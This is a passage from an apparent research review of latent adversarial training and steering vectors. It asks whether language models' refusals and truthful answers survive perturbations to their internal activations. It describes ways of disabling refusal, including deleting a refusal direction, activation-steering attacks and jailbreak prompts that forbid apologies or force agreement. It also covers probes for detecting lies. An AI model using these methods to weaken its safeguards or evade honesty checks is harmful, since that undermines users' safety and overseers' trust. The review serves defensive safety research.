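Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how untargeted LAT changes the internals of Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the model's activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences within pairs, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding-space training. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions.

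They then attacked refusal by deleting a direction. They computed a refusal direction r, the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, scaled it to length one, and removed it from every activation:

h' = h − (r·h)r.

The table shows how many of 520 test requests each model still refused, depending on which model had supplied the direction.

| Model under attack | Direction from the original model | Direction from the embedding-trained model | Direction from the LAT model |
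|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | Not reported | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 25.8% | Not reported | 16.9% |

When attacked with a direction computed from its own activations, the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests, while the other two models refused 20.4% and 38.1% under their own directions. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but each figure comes from a different attack, and the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is within sampling error. When the models faced the same direction, the LAT model refused at least as often as the others. LAT did clearly produce a better direction for attackers, since the LAT model's direction was the most effective against all three models. If honesty training had the same effect, it could give attackers a more effective way to turn off a model's honesty.

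### Factual tests as a check on side effects

None of the LAT experiments on refusal and hidden triggers was designed to make a model more truthful. They include factual tests to check that training has not damaged the model. For this purpose, Sheshadri and colleagues report scores on MMLU and, for some models, on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions.

Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT in unlearning experiments, where the goal was for Zephyr 7B to answer questions about hazardous biology incorrectly. During training, an adversary tried to bring the knowledge back. The model's score on multiple-choice biology questions fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with one unlearning method alone, and to 26.9% when they added LAT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So LAT can change whether a model gives factual answers, although researchers have demonstrated this only by suppressing them. Retraining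 on two examples still restored some of the knowledge, closing about 60% of the gap between the models unlearned with LAT and the original one, compared with about 75% without LAT.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) gives MC1 and MC2 scores on TruthfulQA for models after ordinary refusal LAT. MC1 measures how often the model ranks the correct answer first, and MC2 is the probability-share score described earlier.

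| Model | MC1 before | MC1 after LAT | MC2 before | MC2 after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.370 | 0.332 | 0.524 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.307 | 0.286 | 0.462 | 0.478 |

In both models, one score fell and the other rose, so the results don't show whether LAT made the models more or less truthful. The Llama 2 model's score on harmless requests also fell from 0.78 to 0.13, so a model can evidently become almost unusable while its MC2 score rises. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 96% compliance for their own Llama 2 model, so the size of the damage depends on the test or the training run.

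Merzouk and colleagues explain that multiple-choice tests with uncontroversial questions don't detect when a model has become more likely to refuse, so they also used 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, and the LAT version refused 99%. A model that refuses this often tells fewer lies on sensitive subjects simply because it says less about them.

### The nearest attempts at truthfulness

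Le and colleagues came closest to applying LAT to honesty. They trained models on self-descriptions instead of harmful requests, teaching them to agree with 45 statements of good traits and disagree with 21 of bad ones. The bad traits covered malice, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). The adversary pushed the model toward the wrong response each time. On Llama 3, this training reduced the success rate of direct harmful requests from 17% to 5%, and most other attacks almost stopped working.

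They did not test whether the model became less sycophantic or made fewer things up. Its MC2 score rose from 0.524 to 0.574, but ordinary refusal LAT had already raised it to 0.566, so there is little reason to credit the honesty statements for the gain. The score barely changed on Llama 2.

The training target can also be false. If a model that often makes things up learns to deny it, LAT makes the false denial harder to dislodge. In their follow-up, Merzouk and colleagues instruct the model to be "as honest and accurate as possible" in its self-assessment while training it toward fixed responses. Their published statements don't cover hallucination or sycophancy, and training the model to reject one of them, "I contradict others", if anything encourages sycophancy. They also cite evidence that models' descriptions of their own traits often fail to predict their behaviour.

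*ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) does aim to improve factual accuracy through adversarial training, but its adversary has a different role. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains a small external network, the regulator, to rewrite the model's activations at one layer. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the rewritten activations from those the model has when the prompt already contains the correct answer. The regulator learns to fool the critic by putting the model into something like the state it is in when the answer is in the prompt. This does not train the model to stay truthful while someone perturbs its activations.

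The regulator raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 13.8% to 47.0%. DoLa, an existing method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, reached 45.4%. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose only from 21.0% to 26.9%, and two prompting methods did slightly better. Dasgupta and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to reference answers, so part of the gain may come from more direct wording. They also tried training on bad examples as well as good ones to improve safety, but dropped this approach for facts because checking the false examples would have taken too long.

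Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, added random noise to selected layers while training models on 832 simple questions and answers. Mistral 7B's accuracy on causes of disease rose from 93.3% to 100%, but its accuracy on animals and paintings fell below the original model's. The test had only 208 questions in 17 categories, so one or two answers can produce a change of this size. Random noise is also much weaker than an optimised attack.

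Activation consistency training targets sycophancy directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes running a model on a plain question and again on the same question with added text, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. Training then moves the activations from the second run toward those from the first. This reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the model's answers to the plain questions. Both methods protect only against the kinds of added text the developer thought to include, whereas LAT would search for the disturbance.

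Two other methods change how much a model hallucinates without training it to resist perturbation. *Adversarial Representation Engineering* (2024) describes editing models to hallucinate more or less and testing them on TruthfulQA. In *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026) amplify the activation entries most associated with hallucination, then defend the model by cancelling the excess while the model runs.

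### What honesty training would need

Sheshadri and colleagues' method could be adapted to honesty by changing the training examples. Each would need a prompt about a known belief of the model, an answer that states this belief and an answer that contradicts it. The developer could measure beliefs as MASK does and keep only propositions on which the model answers consistently. The prompt could give the model a reason to lie, as MASK's pressure prompts do. The adversary would push the model toward the contradicting answer, and training would reward the honest one.

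This avoids some of the checking that deterred Dasgupta and colleagues. The bad answer only has to contradict what the model says in neutral conditions, and a program or a second model can check that without looking up the facts. The developer does still need the facts to decide which beliefs are worth protecting:

| What the model believes | Answer to reward | Answer for the adversary to seek | Main danger |
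|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The truth | A falsehood | The model ignores good evidence against its answer |
| A falsehood | None until the developer has corrected the belief | None | Training entrenches the error |
| Nothing consistent | "I don't know" | A confident guess | The model says "I don't know" too often |

The second row poses a problem whichever answer the developer rewards. Rewarding the model for stating its false belief encourages honesty but makes the error harder to correct. Rewarding the truth teaches the model to say something it doesn't believe, at least until its belief changes. The safest course is to leave such questions out of LAT and correct the facts separately.

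L_benign would need its own examples. Ordinary questions would help preserve general knowledge. The developer should also include requests for fiction and role play, where a false sentence isn't a lie, and prompts that contain a sound correction, where the model should change its answer.

### How it could go wrong

Latent adversarial training might teach a model to ignore legitimate corrections. Suppose a user shows the model a new medical guideline that overturns what it learned earlier. The guideline can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations, and adversarial training has taught the model to keep its answer when its activations change. Nobody knows how well a model could distinguish the effect of good evidence from that of an attack. MASK excludes prompts with supposed new evidence, so a model could start ignoring corrections without any change in its MASK score.

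Training could also reinforce errors. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, trojans sometimes grew stronger even though the training data contained no examples of them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen misbehaviour a model already has. LAT similarly trains a model to keep its answers, and a popular misconception that the model states consistently would pass the belief check.

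A third danger is that the model overshoots. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes training models on sycophantic answers while adding a vector to their activations. If the vector pushes toward sycophancy, training needs to change the weights less, and once the vector is removed the model can be less sycophantic than it would be after ordinary training on the same answers. If the vector pushes away from sycophancy, training has to change the weights more to compensate, and the model can end up more sycophantic. LAT resembles the second case because the adversary always pushes against the answer that training rewards, and the compensation remains after the adversary is removed. This may be part of why refusal LAT produced a model that refused 99% of harmless prompts. Honesty LAT might produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

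Finally, the attack might have nothing to do with lying. An adversary with a separate perturbation for every prompt can force almost any answer, so the model may only learn to resist having the word "Yes" written into its activations. Keeping the adversary out of the late layers would help, a point made in the Surgeon proposal. Another option is a universal attack, which uses a single perturbation across many prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that such attacks might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's bad outputs.

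An experiment could address most of these concerns with models small enough for one GPU. It would compare LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and with random noise of the same size, to see whether the adversary adds anything. It would test the models on topics and kinds of pressure that were absent from training, and count evasions separately from honest statements. It would show each model sound and unsound corrections, and record how often it changed its answer for each.

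## Steering a model toward or away from the truth

A steering experiment starts with a direction in the model's activations that separates truth from falsehood, unlike an optimised attack, which can force almost any answer. The researcher then shifts the activations along that direction to see whether the model's answers change.

### How researchers find a truth direction

To find a truth direction, a researcher needs two sets of examples that differ in truth and in little else. These can be statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", or they can be the same questions under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to lie. The researcher runs the model on all of them and stores the activation of the last token at a chosen layer. There are several ways to turn the stored activations into a direction:

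- **Difference of means.** Subtract the mean activation for the false or lying examples from the mean for the true or honest ones.
- **Probe weights.** Train a probe that estimates the probability of truth as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where h is the activation and w and b are learned. The vector w points toward activations that the probe rates as more likely to be true.
- **Principal component analysis.** Take the difference within each pair of examples, and find the single axis along which these differences vary most. The method doesn't say which end of the axis is the honest one, so the researcher has to check.

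A steering direction derived from pairs of statements tracks whether the model treats a text as true, while one derived from pairs of instructions tracks whether the model is about to answer honestly. If a researcher asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack and pushes the model toward "true", the model might treat the idea in the question as true and answer "Yes". A push toward honesty should instead make its answer match its beliefs.

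Steering assumes that a model encodes whether a statement is true along a direction in its latent space, and that later layers use this information to produce the answer. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Adding the direction tests whether it can change answers, and deleting it, as Abbas and colleagues did with refusal, tests whether the answers depend on it.

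### Early interventions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on each of a model's attention heads to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs toward truth before every new token. The shift was α·σ·θ, where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. Larger shifts made the model less helpful. Because TruthfulQA doesn't separate honesty from knowledge, the gain could reflect either.

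The patching study by Campbell and colleagues deals more directly with lying, because they chose statements that a smaller model could already classify confidently. They trained probes to detect whether a statement was true, one set while Llama 2 70B was instructed to be honest and another while it was instructed to lie. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained under one instruction also worked under the other, with up to 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10%, and the two sets of probe weights pointed in nearly opposite directions. When instructed to lie, the model seems to compute whether the statement is true, then reverse the result around layers 19 to 23. A late "truth direction" may therefore track the model's upcoming answer more than its internal representation of whether the statement is true.

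Campbell and colleagues also narrowed their patch to 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the model's heads. When they copied only these heads' outputs from the honest run, the lying model reached 83% accuracy on scientific facts, compared with 64% when they copied every head in the five layers. They had chosen the heads using 50 examples from that topic. With the same prompts on other topics, the patched model got between 40% and 72% right, so patching these heads still helped, but less reliably.

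Patching is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copied outputs may have carried the correct answer from one run to the other without switching off any tendency to lie. A steering vector that is the same for every question can't carry each question's answer.

### Depth-weighted steering on MASK

Góral and colleagues tried steering for honesty on MASK, which checks whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its answers in neutral conditions. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They computed an honesty direction for each layer by applying principal component analysis to activation differences between honest and dishonest prompts.

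Many steering studies push at a single layer. Góral and colleagues spread the push over many layers, giving layer ℓ the weight

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the layer with the strongest push and σ sets how quickly the push fades on either side. A layer at distance σ from the peak gets 61% of the full push, and one at distance 2σ gets 14%.

This raised the honesty score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. The results for three other models show how much the choice of layers matters:

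| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

According to the abstract, steering many layers beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of the seven models, but according to the conclusion, it beat single-layer steering in five. In the two models that Góral and colleagues also fine-tuned for honesty, steering many layers gave a larger gain than fine-tuning. None of the scores quoted here is above 41, so the steered models were still far from reliably honest.

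Góral and colleagues chose the layers and strengths using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores for the whole benchmark, which probably makes steering look slightly better than it is. Even so, single-layer steering made the two Qwen models less honest. Either no setting helped these models, or the setting that did best on that quarter failed on the rest.

Another experiment compared different ways of dividing a fixed total push between layers. In both models tested, the bell-shaped schedule beat an even spread, a random one and an even spread over a narrow band of layers. All four versions used the same honesty directions, so the comparison shows that depth matters but doesn't show whether the directions do. A strong push in any direction might disrupt the model's response to a pressure prompt. The experiment had no control with random directions of the same length, which would test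 this.

The gains could reflect a shift between lies and evasions, or a change in the neutral answers that define the model's belief. Separate rates for lies, evasions and accuracy would distinguish these explanations.

### A "dishonesty direction" that did not steer

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) looked for a dishonesty direction in models trained to give wrong answers. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models (1.4 billion to 9 billion parameters), one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The dishonesty direction was the difference between the two versions' mean activations.

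Probes separated the two versions almost perfectly, scoring 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the five models, where guessing would score 0.5. The best probes on the models before fine-tuning had scored between 0.725 and 0.838. But Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies of each model on data unrelated to honesty, and probes could tell those apart almost perfectly too. Fine-tuning evidently changes a model in a way that a probe can detect, whatever the training data contained. That change pointed in a different direction from the dishonesty direction, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The dishonesty direction was also closely tied to the wording of the questions, since its score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when they were paraphrased.

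Zolfaghari next added the direction to the version trained on correct answers. In a pilot, the effects were negligible or inconsistent. The later experiment used 60 questions for each setting and measured the size of the push in multiples of the activation's average length. Positive values push toward dishonesty, and the table shows the percentage of answers scored as incorrect.

| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
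|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 78 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 50 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 55 |

In Llama, positive and negative pushes of one activation length raised the share of wrong answers by about the same amount. If the direction controlled honesty, the negative push should have lowered that share. The standard error of each figure is about 6.5 percentage points, so most of the other differences could be due to chance.

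The sampled text explains much of this. The answers were coherent without a push, but many answers with a push of one activation length or more were just the same token or phrase repeated. The scoring program compared each response with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, so its scores for gibberish mean very little. Zolfaghari drew no conclusion about whether the direction affects answers, and suggested trying pushes shorter than one activation length.

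Another reason not to read this as a failed attempt to control lying is that the models may have been mistaken rather than lying. Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" but doesn't claim that the models still knew the correct answers. If they had learned the falsehoods they repeated, there may have been no honest state for a steering vector to restore.

### Personas and the route to the answer

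Role play provides the strongest evidence against a single truth direction that controls answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models endorsed between 41% and 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings for these falsehoods also moved closer to those for true statements.

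That is what one would expect if the persona changed the answer by changing the model's judgement of truth. Ghosh tested this explanation by removing the truth directions, and the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raises endorsement from 5% to 65%, reducing that effect by 13% would still leave endorsement at about 57%. Most of the effect must have reached the answer in some other way.

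Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well from a direction that does little to produce it. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning had instilled the persona.

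Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A model might store the same judgement in several places, or in a form no single direction captures, in which case removing the directions a probe finds would leave much of it intact. The result therefore rules out dependence on these directions more firmly than dependence on a judgement of truth.

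Role play isn't lying in MASK's sense either, because a model playing a scholar from 1500 isn't trying to convince anyone that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test whether a persona changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. The accompanying post, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a useful control that compares falsehoods the persona should believe with falsehoods on the same topics that it should reject. If a probe rates only the first group as truer under the persona, the effect is specific to the persona's beliefs and isn't just a general weakening of the model's distinction between true and false.

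An earlier comparison also found that probes and answers can disagree without any deception. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, the speaker described plotting the two against each other and finding no distinct group of cases in which the model seemed to know the truth and intend to deceive. Probes and outputs looked more like two different ways of making a prediction, and combining them gave complementary results. So a probe rating an answer as false is not enough to show that the model lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) similarly say that recent lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

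Ghosh's result is compatible with the gains that Góral and colleagues found on MASK, because adding a direction can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. The two studies also used different kinds of direction, one from statements and the other from prompts about honesty. But an evaluator running a stress test wants to learn about the mechanism by which the model would lie in use, and adding a direction that changes answers through a different mechanism may miss it.

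### One vector, four tasks

Even a direction that affects answers may have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment.

The hypothesis in Hewitt's title is that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. People often take this to imply that adding more of a direction gives more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt's four-task vector is a counterexample to the first implication. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task, which is a counterexample to the second.

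One objection is that gradient descent optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference of means between true and false statements might correspond to a concept. Hewitt replies that there is no reason to consider a mean of activations more natural, since vectors from gradient descent generally steer better and damage the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters would need to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

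That reply assigns the burden of proof correctly for a general claim about directions. It doesn't show that any published truth direction behaves this way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. Fort's experiments also make the result less surprising, since a single activation in them could determine a hundred tokens or more. A vector has thousands of entries, so a search can find one that encodes several unrelated instructions.

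A truth vector that makes a model more truthful at strength 2 won't necessarily make it even more truthful at strength 4, or less truthful at strength −2. Both effects would follow if the model responded linearly to the vector, but a real network may not, so testers have to read the answers at each strength to find out.

### How reliable steering vectors are

A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, for every behaviour tested, a vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and on some inputs it produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. It also found that models can be easier to steer toward a particular answer position or token. A vector built to favour true answers might therefore partly favour option A, which would look like truthfulness on a test where option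 A is usually correct.

The effect of steering also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (2025) reported that many models showed no improvement from the steering methods it tested and that some got worse.

Researchers can partly predict when a vector will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built vectors for six models from 38 multiple-choice datasets, five of them about truthfulness. For each dataset they measured the gap between the logits of the desired and undesired answers at a range of strengths, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. They compared it with how well the two sets of training activations separate:

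SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the difference between the two means and each trace Tr Σ adds up the variances of one set's entries. The ratio is high when the sets are far apart compared with the spread inside each.

The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation held up when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between layers and datasets. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, a high ratio went with a vector that pointed close to that direction. Braun (2026) also found, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that vectors are more reliable when the differences within the training pairs point in similar directions.

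As Bhattarai and Alhanai say, these are correlations, and a researcher can't rely on them alone. Zolfaghari's two sets of activations were almost perfectly separable, but steering along the direction between them had no usable effect. One likely reason is that Zolfaghari's sets came from two separately trained models, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai took both of theirs from the same model.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test in *FaithSteer-BENCH* whether a steering method would be usable in practice. They choose each vector's strength on separate data and then keep it fixed. At that strength, a method must produce the intended behaviour on ordinary prompts, leave the model's general abilities mostly intact, and keep working when the prompt adds a role, uses another template or appears in another language or encoding.

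The table gives accuracy on their multiple-choice hallucination questions under ordinary conditions. Contrastive activation addition adds a difference of means, and the PCA method adds a direction found by principal component analysis.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
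| Inference-Time Intervention | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| PCA | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Inference-Time Intervention gained 30 points on one Llama model and nothing on Qwen. The PCA method, which was meant to improve accuracy, halved it on the smaller Llama model. These models are old, and they were tested on picking an option rather than stating anything, so we can infer little about current systems from these results. The results do show that a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

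Changing the prompt reduced some of the gains from steering. Contrastive activation addition raised Llama 2 7B's score on ordinary hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.78, on the measure Ding and colleagues used to choose the steering strength. When the prompt added a role, the steered model scored 0.67. If the unsteered model's score did not change, steering gained less than half as much as before. Adding a role lowered the score by 0.05 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama and on Gemma, and made almost no difference on Qwen, where steering had helped little.

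### When a model withstands the push

If an evaluator pushes a model away from the truth along a probe's direction and the model's answers stay true, the model may be robustly honest, or the direction may not affect its answers.

The logit gap shows how easily the second can happen. In the earlier invented example, with a gap D of 4 and a gradient of length g = 0.5, the best attack needed a push of length 8. If a probe's direction makes an angle θ with the direction of that attack, the push it needs is

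D/(g·cos θ).

Suppose a push of length 8 in one direction flips the model's answer, and the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with that direction. A push along the probe's direction would then need a length of 160 to flip the answer, which is more than the activation's own length of 100. The evaluator could not push that far without wrecking the text. Even a probe with perfect accuracy could have a cosine this small, because probes are trained to detect truth, not to find what changes the answer.

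The evaluator therefore needs a positive control, a case in which the push is known to work. The evaluator can, for example, instruct the model to lie about facts it knows and then push it toward honesty. If the model begins to answer truthfully while its text stays fluent, pushing in this direction at this strength can affect its answers. The evaluator can then remove the instruction, apply the same push in reverse and count how many true answers stay true. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of any change comes from the disturbance alone.

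The test also needs equal numbers of questions whose false answer is "Yes" and "No". If the false answer were always "Yes", a vector that only makes "Yes" more likely would pass the positive control and appear to make the model lie. The evaluator should also report results for each question, because an average effect of zero could mean that the push did nothing, or that it had the intended effect on half the questions and the opposite effect on the rest.

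A positive control covers only the kind of falsehood used in it. A direction that undoes an instruction to lie might have no effect on a model playing a persona, or on one that slants its answers to please a client. To test each case, the evaluator can delete the direction while the model is giving false answers. If the false answers continue, as most of them did in Ghosh's experiment, they don't depend on that direction, and a model that resists pushes along it may still give in to the kind of pressure that produced those answers.

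## Truthful answers and refusals under the same perturbations

In the few studies that perturb both refusals and truthful answers, refusals usually break more easily. The size of the difference is uncertain because most of these studies used different vectors for the two behaviours, or tested refusals under pressure and factual answers without it. Some vectors also affect both behaviours, so steering a model toward truthful answers can make it more willing to help with harmful requests.

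### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu made an early comparison of truthfulness and refusal in 2023, using two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B. They tested truthfulness on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to classify whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. They tested refusal on 700 toxic prompts about minority groups and on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each model either answered freely or chose between two options.

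The table shows percentages before and after the attack, except in the last column, which gives the number of informative but false answers out of 817. That number is calculated from the published figures by subtracting the informative answers that were also true from all informative answers.

| Model and format | True and informative | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmful requests | Informative falsehoods |
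|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, free answer | 65.5 → 55.3 | 97.3 → 17.0 | 75.6 → 48.3 | 69 → 119 |
| Llama 2, two options | 65.1 → 54.1 | 91.1 → 3.0 | 76.0 → 23.1 | 57 → 142 |
| Vicuna, free answer | 29.4 → 25.2 | 62.7 → 2.7 | 81.9 → 1.7 | 141 → 134 |
| Vicuna, two options | 25.2 → 7.8 | 86.1 → 77.9 | 95.6 → 54.5 | 245 → 1 |

On average, true and informative answers fell by 10.68 percentage points, and refusals of toxic prompts fell by 59.18 points. Refusals of harmful requests fell by about 40 points in Llama 2 and 61 in Vicuna.

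The largest apparent loss of truthfulness was in Vicuna with two options, where the attack made the model evasive, or perhaps incoherent, and this lowered the combined score. The share of informative answers fell from 55.20% to 7.96%, which leaves 65 answers, of which 64 were true. Before the attack, 245 informative answers had been false. Vicuna was already behaving oddly in this format before the attack, when it refused 86% of harmless prompts taken from Wikipedia.

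Under the perturbations, Llama 2 gave 50 more informative but false answers in one format and 85 more in the other, increases of about 6 and 10 percentage points. Its refusals of toxic prompts fell by 80 and 88 percentage points. In Vicuna's free answers, the number of informative falsehoods hardly changed, while refusals almost disappeared.

Larger models were no more resistant. The score for true and informative answers fell by 10 to 12 points in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. Wang and Shu compare the average fall to the gap between the 70B model (50.18%) and the 13B model (41.86%). But their 7B model scored higher than either, so this comparison is of little use for judging how serious the fall was.

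Wang and Shu attacked truthfulness and refusal with the same method but different vectors. They computed a new vector for each dataset and tuned its strength using the measure they wanted to damage. The results therefore compare the best truthfulness attack they found with the best refusal attacks, and one search may simply have gone better than the other.

### Vectors built for other purposes

One way around this problem is to use vectors not designed for either behaviour. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They added the vectors to six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

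They also combined the vectors with two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. One forbids the model to apologise or to use words such as "cannot". The other tells it to begin by agreeing to help. Under these prompts, the success rate of harmful requests rose by as much as 57 points with some vectors and fell by as much as 50 with others. Without a jailbreak, the change was typically below 15 points.

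Li and colleagues tested three of the vectors, but not the one for hallucination, on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Most scores changed by less than 5 points. The two exceptions on MMLU were a fall of 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and a rise of 12.3 points in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The factual scores are weaker evidence than they seem that factual answers survive perturbations that destroy refusals. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU with and without steering. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the score had almost no room to fall. On TriviaQA, the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, in all 24 steered runs. With the same vectors, Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score ranged from 42.9% to 58.4%. An active vector would probably have changed at least a few TriviaQA answers, so the steering may not have been active in those runs.

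The 57-point change also came from jailbreak prompts, which pressed the model to comply, whereas nothing in MMLU or TriviaQA presses a model to answer falsely. Harmful requests without a jailbreak are a fairer comparison, and for those the gap between the effects on refusals and on factual answers is much smaller.

### Noise and gradient attacks on refusals

Gu and colleagues have the most detailed results on how refusals respond to perturbations in arbitrary directions. They tested 100 AdvBench requests on 12 models, perturbing each intermediate layer in turn. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer when they attacked the most vulnerable layer.

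| Model | Random noise | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 45% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 82% |

Without a perturbation, the tuned models almost never gave harmful answers. Random noise removed much of the difference between them and their base versions, and the gradient-based attack removed all of it. This fits Gu and colleagues' view that safety training changes what a model says without stabilizing the internal states behind its refusals. But these perturbations were very large, each with the same magnitude as the activation itself.

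The gradient-based attack worked even though its published formula should make the chosen harmful text less likely. It produced more harmful answers than the same procedure did when applied to the text of a refusal. Either the software subtracts the vector instead of adding it, or the disturbance matters more than its direction.

Gu and colleagues then trained six models to keep their original responses under random noise. On held-out tests, this reduced the attack's average success rate by 7 to 35 points. The most vulnerable layer often changed, for example from layer 14 to layer 19 in the tuned Qwen model, so an evaluator who tests only the layer that was weakest before training may overestimate the improvement. A later version, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also reports that some prompts are vulnerable whichever layer the attacker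 chooses.

The trained models mostly kept their scores in arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, which shows that training did little damage to ordinary abilities. Gu and colleagues had blended each trained model with the original until its commonsense score was within 5 points of where it started. They ran the arithmetic and commonsense tests without noise, so the scores don't show whether the noise that makes a model stop refusing would also change a correct answer.

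Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, found a smaller effect from random steering vectors. In the paper's first version, these vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13% and reports a comparable risk from vectors for harmless concepts. Those vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Comparing these results with truthfulness would still require asking factual questions under the same random vectors.

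### Does refusal depend on one direction?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues gave what has become the standard explanation for fragile refusals. They computed a candidate direction at each layer by the difference of means, as Abbas and colleagues later did, and chose the one whose deletion left the fewest refusals. The chosen direction also had to cause refusals when added to harmless prompts, and deleting it had to leave the model's output on harmless prompts almost unchanged.

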